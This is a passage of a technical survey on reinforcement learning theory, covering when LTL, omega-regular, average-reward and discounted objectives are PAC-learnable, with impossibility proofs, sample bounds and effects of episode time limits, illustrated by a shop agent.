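The method for finitary goals is to build an automaton that determines within $H$ steps whether the goal is met, give a reward of 1 if it is, and apply an existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards. The upper bound on the data this requires contains a term in $H^4$, which is above $10^{22}$ for a deadline of 500,000 steps. The agent may need far less data than that, but "learnable" here does not mean learnable in a reasonable time.

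### Two shops that look the same

The impossibility proof uses two small environments. Suppose the shop agent has a red and a blue tool for moving the customer records, and its goal is to finish the move eventually. In one version of the shop, each use of the red tool finishes the move with probability $p$, and each use of the blue tool destroys the records with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing changes. In the other version, the tools swap roles. In both versions, an agent that keeps using the right tool is certain to succeed eventually, and one that keeps using the wrong tool is certain to fail.

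1. Until a tool has an effect, the two shops produce identical data. The probability of seeing no effect in $N$ uses is $(1-p)^N$.
2. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two shops add up to 1. An effect is certain to come eventually, and its timing does not depend on which tool the agent uses. If the agent is using the red tool at that moment, it succeeds in one shop and fails in the other, and the blue tool reverses this.
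3. For ε below 1/2, no policy is therefore ε-optimal in both shops. An algorithm that has seen no effect must return a bad policy at least half the time in at least one of them.
4. In that shop, the probability of a bad policy is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, so

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, this is roughly $2.3/p$.

| Probability of an effect, $p$ | Samples needed, at least | Time at one use a minute |
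|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 230 | 4 hours |
| 0.001 | about 2,300 | 1.6 days |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million | 4.4 years |

The shop has three states and two actions in every row. If an algorithm guarantees an $N$ based only on those numbers, the guarantee fails when $p$ is small enough.

Accepting a worse policy doesn't help, because the bound is the same for ε = 0.4 as for ε = 0.01. Better exploration doesn't help either, because the proof already allows the algorithm to try any action in any state any number of times. The proof also allows the final policy to depend on the whole history, but this doesn't let the agent correct itself after deployment, because the first informative event either completes the move or destroys the records.

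### How the proof covers every goal that stays open

For other goals, Yang and colleagues keep the same pair of environments and change the labels. They look for a pattern that can repeat forever and a way of leaving it that reverses the verdict no matter how many times the pattern has repeated. They call a history with this property uncommittable.

| Goal | Repeating pattern | Verdict if it repeats forever | What reverses the verdict |
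|---|---|---|---|
| F *goal* | Steps without the goal | Violated | Reaching the goal |
| G *safe* | Safe steps | Satisfied | One unsafe step |
| G F *backup* | Steps with a backup | Satisfied | No further backups |
| F G *stable* | Stable steps | Satisfied | Endless outages |

For G F *backup*, the shop makes a backup at every step while the agent waits for a tool to take effect. The right tool eventually guarantees that backups continue forever, while the wrong tool eventually ends them. Satisfying the goal is then the same problem as finishing the move, so the same bound applies.

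Every goal that is not finitary has an uncommittable history. The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the goal. If no accepting cycle led to a rejecting one, success would be certain once the automaton entered an accepting cycle, so a finite log could prove every success. If no rejecting cycle led to an accepting one, a finite log could prove every failure. If both were true, the automaton could not cycle forever without a verdict, and some fixed number of steps would decide every history, so the goal would be finitary. A goal that is not finitary must therefore have a cycle from which the verdict can still change. This reasoning uses only the automaton, so it applies to omega-regular goals as well as LTL.

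### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more data when the decisive event is rarer. They tested 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning LTL goals into rewards, including those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., with three learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA(λ)). In the environment with two tools, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They ran each setting many times and recorded how often the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best.

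For each $p$, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and smaller values of $p$ required more samples. Results were similar for the other algorithms and in a second environment, a grid with cells that trap the agent. In practice, an engineer doesn't know $p$ and so can't tell which curve applies.

The paper describes the growth in the number of samples as exponential. But $p$ shrinks by the same factor from one setting to the next, so a requirement proportional to $1/p$ would also look exponential across the settings. The lower bound is roughly proportional to $1/p$. For a 90% success rate, it rises from 16 samples at $p = 0.1$ to about 1,600 at $p = 0.001$. The experiment can't establish that no better algorithm exists, so that claim rests on the theorem. The experiment does show that 15 working algorithms depend on $p$, which their users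 don't know, and that they learn the task if $p$ is not too small.

### When a tiny error reverses the outcome

A data store that has the same nonzero risk of losing customer data at every time step is certain to lose some eventually. If success means never losing data, raising that risk from zero to one in a million per step lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0.

Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if a sufficiently accurate model always leads to a nearly optimal policy. More precisely, for every environment and every ε > 0, there must be a margin such that, if all of a model's transition probabilities are within that margin of the true ones, any policy that is optimal in the model is ε-optimal in the environment.

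They prove that G *safe* is not robust (Theorem 7), using an example adapted from earlier work. In a version set in a shop, the agent can leave the data in the current store or send them to an archive. In reality the store is perfectly safe and the archive always destroys the data. Suppose the agent's model gives the store a one-in-a-million chance of losing the data at each step, and gives the archive a one-in-a-million chance of keeping them safe forever. In the model, data left in the store are certain to be lost eventually, so the best policy is to send them to the archive at once. In reality this policy always fails, while leaving the data in the store always succeeds. The same happens however small the model's error is.

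Average reward fails in the same way. The average-reward version of G *safe* gives a score of 1 if the store is perfectly safe and 0 if it has any constant risk. Alur and colleagues conclude that average reward is neither robust nor PAC-learnable in general. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives the example of staying in the starting state forever, written both as an LTL formula and as an average reward. In both forms, the agent must see a rare exit from that state before it can tell the safe action from the risky one. Translating a goal into average reward can therefore preserve the best policies without making them easier to find.

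### Counting mistakes instead of stopping

The theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns an algorithm that stops and returns one policy. Alur and colleagues prove a similar result (Theorem 9) under a more lenient definition, in which the algorithm outputs a new policy after every step and never has to indicate that it has finished. The only requirement is that, with high probability, at most $N$ of its policies fall short of ε-optimality, no matter when they occur. No algorithm can meet this requirement for G *safe*.

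Suppose the data start in data centre A, and the agent can move them to B at any time but can't bring them back. One centre has no risk of losing the data, and the other has a small, constant risk. The agent should stay if A is safe and move at once if B is safe, but no policy is nearly best in both cases.

Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with a probability of 90%, to make at most 1,000 mistakes, and consider its first 2,001 policies. If the risk of loss is one in 20,000 per step, the chance of seeing no loss in that time is more than 90%, whichever data centre is unsafe. If no loss occurs, the data look the same in both cases. Each of the 2,001 policies is wrong in at least one case, so more than 1,000 of them are wrong in one of the two cases. The guarantee therefore fails in at least one case. For a larger allowance of mistakes, the same argument works with a smaller risk.

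Alur and colleagues prove this for one type of safety goal and note that the proof also works for F *goal*. Yang and colleagues prove it for every goal that is not finitary, which gives them an exact boundary.

### Why discounted goals escape

Small errors in a model have small effects on discounted values. The table compares stores with different risks. The discounted column shows the value of receiving a reward of 1 per step until the first loss, rescaled so that a perfectly safe store is worth 1.

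| Risk of loss per step | Never lose data | Average reward | Safe for 1,000 steps | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One in a million | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| One in a thousand | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| One in a hundred | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.50 |

At γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-million risk lowers the value by only about 0.0001, so the agent can find a nearly best policy for this score without knowing whether the risk is zero or one in a million. The risk matters more as γ approaches 1, and it halves the value when the effective horizon is a million steps.

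Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two infinite histories with the same first $H$ steps have scores within ε of each other. A goal that a history either satisfies or violates has scores of 0 and 1, so it is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary.

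For a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step $H$ is worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps determine the score to within 1% of the maximum possible score. At γ = 0.9999, the same precision takes about 46,000 steps, or about a month at one step per minute. Average reward has no such horizon, since two histories that are identical for the first billion steps can still have long-run averages of 0 and 1.

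The proof replaces the objective with one that scores only the first $H$ steps and assumes a fixed, arbitrary continuation. The two objectives never differ by more than ε, so an agent can learn the replacement with a finite-horizon algorithm and lose at most 2ε from the substitution and the learning error combined. But the proof treats every possible history as a separate state, and with three states, three actions and 459 steps, there are about $10^{438}$ histories. Unlike the 2021 theorem, this one does not require the amount of data to grow only polynomially. Far more efficient algorithms exist for discounted rewards on states, but the general condition guarantees only that a finite amount of data is enough.

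Yang and colleagues then show that every computable objective is uniformly continuous. "Computable" means a program can read the history step by step and output the score to any requested accuracy. The program must produce each answer after reading finitely many steps, so later steps cannot change the score by much. This version of the theorem also gives the designer a way to calculate $H$.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An objective that gives 0 to a single, endlessly changing sequence and 1 to every other sequence is not continuous but is trivial to learn, because any simple policy avoids that sequence. The paper reports no known objective in actual use that is learnable for this kind of reason.

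### A guarantee for the wrong objective

Reward machines with discounting meet the condition, and so does Bozkurt's scheme with its two discount factors fixed, so an agent can have a PAC guarantee for those rewards. The guarantee doesn't extend to the LTL goal, because no fixed discount factors make the rewards agree with the goal in every environment. Raising the discount factors brings the rewards closer to the goal but also lengthens the horizon the agent has to learn about.

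*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) illustrates the gap with an experiment in an environment that drew the agent away from the best long-run policy. The discount factor was first set just above the threshold for this environment, so the Blackwell-optimal policy was also best for the discounted rewards. Even so, in all five runs, a PAC algorithm returned a policy that did not even have the highest average reward. When the discount factor was about 0.015 above the threshold, the algorithm returned the Blackwell-optimal policy in all five runs. The failures probably occurred because the competing policies have almost equal values just above the threshold, so the wrong policy is still within the tolerance ε.

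For G *safe*, a designer cannot avoid this by finding a translation that keeps nearly best policies nearly best. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if, for every ε, there is some ε′ such that every policy within ε′ of the best for the rewards is within ε of the best for the goal. They prove that no translation from G *safe* to discounted rewards is robust (Theorem 8), even if the designer may also modify the environment, as Hahn and colleagues do with their random stops.

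The proof uses the store and the archive again. A translation can't use the transition probabilities, so it gives the same rewards for the real shop and for the slightly inaccurate model. Because discounted rewards are robust, a policy that is optimal for the rewards in an accurate enough model is also nearly optimal for them in the real shop. A robust translation would make that policy nearly optimal for the goal in both the shop and the model, but no such policy exists.

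The theorem holds even if ε′ depends on the transition probabilities, so adjusting the required accuracy to each environment would not help. The proof assumes that each step in the modified environment takes a bounded number of steps in the real one. Alur and colleagues leave open what happens without that limit, though they note that simulating such an environment could be very slow.

### Getting it right without knowing when

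An agent can still eventually find the best policy. Alur and colleagues asked in 2021 whether any algorithm converges to the best value for every LTL goal. Le and colleagues answered yes in 2024 by translating each goal into an average-reward problem and solving it with discount factors that approach 1.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, prove a stronger result for F *goal*, that with probability 1 their algorithm outputs only optimal policies from some stage onwards. In stage $k$, the algorithm guesses that every possible transition has a probability of at least $1/2^k$, sets both ε and δ to $1/2^k$, and gathers enough data for a PAC guarantee under that guess. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the guess is correct from stage 20 onwards. Eventually ε also becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies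 and the next best, so any policy within ε of optimal must be optimal. The values of δ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many later stages fail.

The algorithm can't identify the stage at which this happens. At stage 10, it may have encountered no rare event because none exists, or because its guess is still a thousand times too high.

Average reward poses a further difficulty even if the agent can recover from any mistake. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes an environment with deterministic transitions and one unknown number, θ. One policy has an average reward of 2 and the other has 2 + θ. If θ is exactly 0, the averages tie and the first policy is better because it earns more at the start, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0.

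Their algorithm treats policies as tied if they differ by less than a slowly shrinking tolerance, and its probability of error goes to zero. But they prove that an algorithm can stop in finite time with a certificate of exact optimality only if the environment has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. Roughly, this is a policy for which no change of action improves the average or, where the averages tie, the bias. The same condition applies whether the agent seeks the best average, the best bias or a Blackwell-optimal policy. This limit concerns exact optimality, so it does not affect an owner who would accept an average of 1.99. But it may be impossible to certify which policy is Blackwell-optimal for a real shop, as opposed to an estimated model of it.

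### How much do worst cases matter?

The impossibility theorems cover all environments, including ones that engineers will never encounter. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms for logical goals work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states. They suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

This objection is right that the theorems do not imply that a particular agent will fail. If the decisive event has a probability of 0.01, for example, an agent may need only a few hundred samples. But the theorems do rule out a guarantee based on the size of the environment alone, so a designer who wants one also needs to know something else, such as a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

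Goals with a deadline can also require an enormous amount of data in the worst case. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on this amount that grows with the smallest of three numbers: the possible action sequences, the candidate policies, and the pairs of states and actions. All three are available before training. For a goal without an end, the number needed to calculate such a bound is a fact about the environment that the agent may not encounter for years.

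The difficult environments can also be simple. Three states and a rare event that the agent can't undo are enough. At δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 2.3 times the average wait for that event. For a fault that happens once in ten years, this is 23 years of experience, which a thousand identical shops could collect in just over a week. But the designer has to know that the fault happens that often. If it happens once in a thousand years, the same shops need more than two years, and their first week of data would probably not include one.

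Even a goal with a deadline can also take a great deal of experience to learn. "Lose no customer data in the next ten years" is finitary, so a PAC algorithm exists. But at one step a minute, if the risk of a loss is constant, a 95% chance of success requires that risk to be no more than about one in 100 million per step. With no other knowledge of the shop, ruling out a higher risk at 95% confidence would take about 580 years of operation without a loss, or seven months without a loss in a thousand identical shops.

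## What makes never-ending goals learnable

The impossibility theorems apply to a learner that has no information about the transition probabilities, is limited to an amount of experience fixed in advance, and must pursue the goal exactly as the designer stated it. Learning becomes possible if the designer drops any one of these conditions, but each option has a drawback.

### Knowing how rare events can be

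Suppose the shop's owner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If the agent uses a tool 4,603 times without losing any data, the chance that it has missed a possible loss is at most 1%. Without knowing that minimum probability, no number of uses without a loss would justify this conclusion.

Perez and colleagues' learning algorithm for all omega-regular goals relies on a related quantity, the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy without memory, the combined state of the shop and the goal's automaton eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that group. The group alone determines whether the history satisfies the goal. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest number of steps within which the history visits every state of such a group twice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The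 MDP's ε-recurrence time $T$ is the longest of these times over all deterministic policies without memory.

In the shop with a red and a blue tool, one tool finishes the database move and the other destroys the records. If each use has an effect with probability $p$, then $T$ is about $2.3/p$ for ε = 0.1. An algorithm that receives $T$ as an input therefore has the information that the impossibility proof assumes is unavailable.

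A designer who knows only the smallest nonzero transition probability, $p_{\min}$, can calculate an upper limit. In the worst case, seeing all $|S|$ states takes a particular path of $|S|$ steps, which occurs with probability $p_{\min}^{|S|}$. Allowing enough attempts for two successes gives

$$T \;\le\; 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}.$$

With 5 states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 3 million steps. It can be far too high. For the two tools with $p = 0.001$, it is 18 billion steps instead of 2,300.

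The algorithm, called ω-PAC, works as follows.

1. It counts an action in a given state as known once the agent has tried it $k$ times there. It uses the observed frequencies for known actions and assumes that every unknown action leads to permanent success.
2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model and runs it for $T$ steps from the start.
3. It updates the model and repeats, until the policy can reach only known actions within $T$ steps.

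The optimism makes the agent explore. If the policy is much worse in reality than in the model, the difference must come from unknown actions, so the agent has a good chance of trying one of them within $T$ steps. With $N$ states and $K$ actions, Perez and colleagues prove that the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$k \ge \frac{N^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2NK}{\delta}.$$

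This is polynomial in every input but can still be very large. In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells forever and avoid a trap. With 12 combined states, 4 actions, $T = 19$, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The run took about 40 minutes, and the policy was guaranteed only to be within 0.3 of the best. But every policy Perez and colleagues observed with this setting was optimal, and they suspect $k$ is larger than necessary. For the two tools with $p = 0.001$, getting within 0.1 of the best with 95% probability requires about 1.5 trillion samples of each action in each state, although the impossibility proof requires only about 2,300.

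The guarantee also depends on the designer supplying a correct $T$. If the decisive event is rarer than the designer believes, the algorithm can stop too early, and the designer can't detect the mistake from the data.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sharper, near-optimal sample bounds for goals that require something to recur forever subject to a constraint. It leaves open the extension to all omega-regular goals.

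### How long recovery takes

For average reward, two other quantities matter. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. The bias span $H$ is the difference in bias between the best and worst starting states under an optimal policy, or how much total reward the agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $H$ is at most $D$.

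Suppose the shop earns 1 per step when it is up and 0 when it is down. On average, it crashes once in 1,000 steps and takes 10 steps to recover, because each restart works with probability 0.1. Then $H$ is about 10, but $D$ is 1,000, because the slowest transition is from "up" to "down". If crashes happen only once in a million steps, $D$ rises to a million but $H$ stays at about 10. The crashes do little harm to the average reward because they are rare and the agent can repair them quickly.

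Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, use $H$ to choose a discount factor. In a weakly communicating environment, the best discounted value of every state is within $H$ of $r^*/(1-\gamma)$, where $r^*$ is the highest average reward. Suppose the agent finds a policy π whose discounted values are at most $H$ below the best ones. By the average-reward identity, its average reward is $1-\gamma$ times a weighted average of its discounted values, so

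$$\bar r(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{r^*}{1-\gamma} - 2H\right) = r^* - 2H(1-\gamma).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1-\varepsilon/H$ makes the loss at most 2ε. With $H = 10$ and ε = 0.01, γ is 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of only 1,000 steps. A discounted problem can replace an endless one here because the agent can recover from anything and the owner accepts a small loss.

Zurek and Chen prove that about $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. In the shop, this is roughly 100,000 samples of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithms. The standard bound for discounted problems would add a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. They avoid this factor by showing that returns vary less when $H$ is small.

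A later paper, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026), settles the required number of samples up to constant factors. It studies the simplest method, which estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated model. This method needs on the order of $SAH\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples if the designer chooses γ using $H$, and $SAD\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ if it maximizes average reward directly. No method that fixes in advance how often it samples each action can do better in the worst case. The direct method does not use $D$, but a designer still needs a bound on $D$ to know how many samples will be enough.

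In environments with irreversible events, the number of samples needed also depends on $B$, the longest expected time, under any policy, before the system settles among states that it will keep revisiting. The 2024 paper proves that about $SA(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough and that this is the best possible rate. In the example with the two tools, $B$ is $1/p$, so the probability of the rare event again determines how many samples are needed. $B$ usually matters for logical goals too, even in a shop that can recover from every fault. For example, once the agent has sent a second price notice, the reward machine for "exactly one notice" can never return to its successful state.

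### Learning without being told the diameter

Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) study the case where neither $H$ nor $D$ is known. In *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, they first show that the agent can't simply estimate $H$. In their example, the agent can earn 1/2 per step in a state that is easy to reach or $R$ per step in one that is hard to reach. If $R$ is just below 1/2, $H$ is 1/2. If $R$ is just above 1/2 and reaching the second state takes 100 steps on average, $H$ is about 50. Telling the two cases apart can take arbitrarily many samples.

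The diameter doesn't jump in this way because it doesn't depend on which policy is best. The Diameter Free Exploration algorithm first finds a number that is between $D$ and $4D$ with high probability, then uses it in place of $H$ in Zurek and Chen's method. For small ε, the algorithm needs about $SAD/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

This is compatible with the theorem that average reward has no PAC algorithm. Tuynman and colleagues assume a communicating environment, which excludes the shop with two tools, where the diameter $D$ is infinite. They also use a weaker definition of PAC. If the algorithm stops, its policy must be good with high probability, but the number of samples may depend on $D$, which the user does not know at the start. For a given number of states and actions, $D$ can be arbitrarily large, so a designer still cannot calculate a limit on the number of samples in advance.

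The assumption that every state is reachable also helps the algorithm decide when to stop. If "down" is on the list of states but the agent has never seen the shop crash, it cannot put an upper limit on the diameter and has to keep sampling. If the shop crashes once in a million steps, estimating the diameter takes on the order of $D^2$, or a trillion, samples of each action in each state, even though a crash hardly affects the average.

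Later algorithms avoid much of this difficulty. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) achieves the rate based on $H$, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing $H$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) presents an algorithm for weakly communicating environments that needs no prior knowledge and stops in finite time, with probability 1, with an ε-optimal policy. This works because any approximate solution of the Bellman equation with error at most ε gives such a policy. The algorithm's sample bound grows with $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is about a million for the shop.

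All these bounds assume a simulator in which the agent can try any action in any state. An agent learning in a real shop has to continue from wherever it is. Tuynman and colleagues prove that no such online algorithm can always succeed with a number of samples polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. In their example, the agent occasionally falls out of the only state that earns rewards and can return only through a particular sequence of actions. An agent that knows the sequence recovers quickly, so $H$ is small. But the agent can't learn the sequence until it falls, which happens rarely, and without the sequence it would lose almost all its long-run reward. They also give an online version of their algorithm, which needs about $SAD^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples when $\varepsilon$ is small.

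### Learning without knowing when to stop

A designer who can't bound the rare events can let learning continue indefinitely. Le and colleagues do this for every omega-regular goal by translating it into an average-reward problem and solving that as a sequence of discounted problems. In stage $k$, their algorithm sets γ to $1-1/k$ and uses an existing PAC algorithm to find a policy within $1/k$ of the best discounted value, with a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$.

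If a policy's average reward is below the best by Δ, its discounted value eventually falls below the best by roughly $k\Delta$. This gap grows while the tolerance shrinks, so from some stage onwards no such policy passes. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

In patch or repair with a 1,000-step repair, patching is the best discounted policy up to stage 1,443. From stage 1,444 onwards, every successful stage produces a policy that chooses the repair. But the general sample bound for discounted problems grows with the cube of the effective horizon and the inverse square of the tolerance, so at stage $k$ it grows as $k^5$. At stage 1,444, this is more than $6 \times 10^{15}$ samples of each action in each state. Le and colleagues suggest reusing data from earlier stages, which would reduce the number of samples needed, but they do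 not bound the total.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that the analysis by Le and colleagues gives no insight into when optimal policies will appear, because it relies on discount factors that are not part of the original problem. Their own algorithm instead uses guesses about the smallest transition probability. In each stage, it computes a lower and an upper estimate of the chance of reaching the goal, counting any probability it has not accounted for as failure in the lower estimate and as success in the upper one. If two states lead only to each other, upper estimates of 1 keep each other at 1 and never fall, so the algorithm merges such loops into single states.

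The algorithm is for F *goal*, but it has wider use. For any omega-regular goal, the states from which some policy is certain to succeed depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The remaining problem, reaching one of those states with the highest possible probability, has the form F *goal*. On standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly. Palasamudram and colleagues guarantee that it eventually returns only optimal policies. They contrast this with regret-free algorithms, which may return non-optimal ones infinitely often.

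### When a learner can certify its policy

Boone and Tuynman determine when an agent in a communicating environment can stop and certify that its policy is exactly optimal. This requires a unique Bellman-optimal policy. Suppose a shop earns 1 per step while it is running and goes down only if the agent shuts it down. While down, it earns nothing until a restart succeeds. Restart A works with probability 0.9 and restart B with probability 0.5.

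Two policies tie for the best average reward, 1, because both keep a healthy shop running and differ only in which restart they would use if it went down. From the down state, restarting with A loses 1.11 units of income on average and restarting with B loses 2, so only the policy with A is Bellman-optimal. The agent can certify this policy because it would remain best if all rewards and probabilities changed slightly, and enough data will rule out any larger change.

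Now suppose both restarts work with probability exactly 0.9. Either choice is optimal, but the agent can never certify that either one is. In one almost identical shop, B works slightly more often than A and a healthy shop crashes once in a billion steps, so only B gives the highest average. Another shop is the same but with A and B swapped. No finite amount of data can exclude both possibilities.

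The rare crashes matter because they keep returning the agent to the down state forever, so its choice there affects the average. The general proof uses the same idea. If several policies are Bellman-optimal, tiny changes to the environment can make different ones uniquely best for average reward. The condition is therefore no weaker for the best average than for the stricter criteria.

The HOPE algorithm sets its tolerance for ties to $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ steps. Estimation errors shrink faster, at roughly $t^{-1/2}$, so they eventually become too small to make a real tie look like a difference. Because the tolerance approaches zero, any real difference eventually exceeds it. The agent stops once every environment still consistent with the data has the same unique Bellman-optimal policy.

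### Putting the discount into the goal

A designer can also replace the goal with one that depends less on the distant future. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. A formula has a score between 0 and 1 instead of being either satisfied or violated. If the goal first appears at step $n$, F *goal* scores $\lambda^n$. If the first unsafe step is $n$, G *safe* scores $1-\lambda^n$, and if every step is safe, it scores 1. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the score from 1.

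These scores are uniformly continuous, so a PAC algorithm can learn the goals. As in the general proof for such objectives, the agent must remember its whole history (here, the sequence of labels) up to a finite horizon, so the proof does not give a practical method.

The scores can differ greatly from the original goal:

| Goal | History | Original goal | Discounted, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
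| F *goal* | Goal first reached at step 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| G *safe* | First unsafe step at 1,000 | 0 | 0.99996 |
| G F *backup* | One backup every 100 steps forever | 1 | 0.38 |
| G F *backup* | A backup at every step for 1,000 steps, then none | 0 | 0.99996 |
| F G *stable* | Unstable for 100 steps, then stable forever | 1 | 0.37 |
| F G *stable* | Stable for 1,000 steps, then unstable forever | 0 | 0.99996 |

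For F *goal* and G *safe*, a history that violates the original goal never scores higher than one that satisfies it. But when outcomes are uncertain, discounting can give a higher score to a policy that is more likely to violate the goal. A policy that is certain to lose customer data at step 1,000 scores 0.99996, while one with a 0.1% risk of immediate loss and no risk afterwards scores 0.999. For G F *backup* and F G *stable*, discounting can reverse the order even if nothing is random, so an agent that stops making backups can score far higher than one that never stops.

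Discounting can also give a high score to attempts at an impossible goal. Alur, Bastani and colleagues consider the formula "always $p$, and eventually not $p$", which no history satisfies. With λ = 0.99, an agent scores about 0.5 by keeping $p$ true for 69 steps and then making it false. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the designer wants a reasonable compromise between conflicting aims.

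If all operators share one discount factor λ, a reward machine can reproduce the score of every history exactly as a discounted sum, so ordinary learning methods apply. This doesn't contradict the impossibility of translating LTL into discounted rewards, because the formula now expresses a different goal. With several discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, the agent waits for a random event, then has to keep one condition true for as long as possible before satisfying another. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best time to hold the first condition is about 69 steps if the event comes immediately, 127 if it comes after 10 steps, and 475 if it comes after 50. The agent therefore needs a counter with no upper limit to act optimally, although finite memory is enough to come within any chosen ε of the optimal score.

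A fixed deadline is simpler than an endless future, but it removes distinctions the designer may care about. Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out that on finite histories, G F $p$ and F G $p$ both mean only that $p$ holds at the last step, so the goal "never stop making backups" would become "make a backup at the end".

A higher λ brings the score closer to the original goal but requires a longer learning horizon. At λ = 0.999, the agent that makes a backup every 100 steps forever scores 0.91 and the one that stops after 1,000 steps scores 0.63, so the ranking is now correct. But an agent that makes a backup at every step and stops after 10,000 steps scores 0.99995. For any λ below 1, an agent that makes a backup at every step can stop late enough to outscore the one that never stops.

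## What episodes, time limits and resets change

Most of the theory above concerns either a single endless history or a simulator that can start in any state. In practice, engineers usually train agents in episodes. Rewards stop counting at a cut-off, the agent may be able to anticipate the ending, and the system is reset regardless of what the agent has done to it. A designer can change each of these features separately, and they affect a never-ending goal in different ways.

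### A cut-off at a known time

In patch or repair, patching earns 1 per step. A repair takes 20 steps, earns nothing until it is complete, and then earns 2 per step. With $n$ steps left before a cut-off, more than 20, and no discounting, patching earns $n$ and repairing earns $2(n-20)$, so repairing is better only if more than 40 steps remain. In a 40-step episode, the two tie at the first step and patching is better at every later one. An agent that maximizes its total reward over such episodes has no reason to learn the repair, however many episodes it goes through.

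A 100-step episode leaves enough time to repair a fault that appears at the start, but not one that appears near the end. Suppose the fault is equally likely to appear at any step.

| Policy in 100-step episodes | Average earnings from the fault to the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Always patch | 50.5 |
| Always repair | 64.8 |
| Repair only if more than 40 steps remain | **68.8** |

The best policy depends on how much time remains. An agent that can see a clock will learn to neglect every fault in the last 40 steps. An agent without a clock has to treat all faults alike, and in long enough episodes it earns more by always repairing than by always patching. Always repairing is also the right policy for a shop that never closes. But in episodes of 67 steps or fewer, always patching earns more, so hiding the clock doesn't help.

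Once the agent with a clock is deployed in a real shop, its behaviour depends on the clock reading the operator gives it. If the clock always reads 100, the agent repairs every fault, as in receding-horizon control. If the clock runs down to zero and stays there, the agent gets an input it never had to act on in training.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives several examples of agents that exploit an ending. In the simplest, staying put gives no reward, while jumping into a trap gives a reward of 1, then -1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment. In another, a simulated one-legged robot had 300 steps to travel as far as possible. With the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. In a third, a driver in a slow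 queue can either wait or overtake at a 10% risk of collision. Without a time limit, a driver who waits is certain to reach the exit eventually. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5.

### An ending at a random time

The equivalence that Dewanto and Gallagher describe, between discounting and a constant chance of ending, follows from a short calculation. Suppose the shop closes for good with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, whatever the agent does, and let $\tau$ be the number of steps before it closes. The shop is still open at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so

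$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(\tau>t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

The shop's expected remaining life is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, however long it has been open. The agent therefore has no final period in which to neglect repairs, and the same policy is best at every step.

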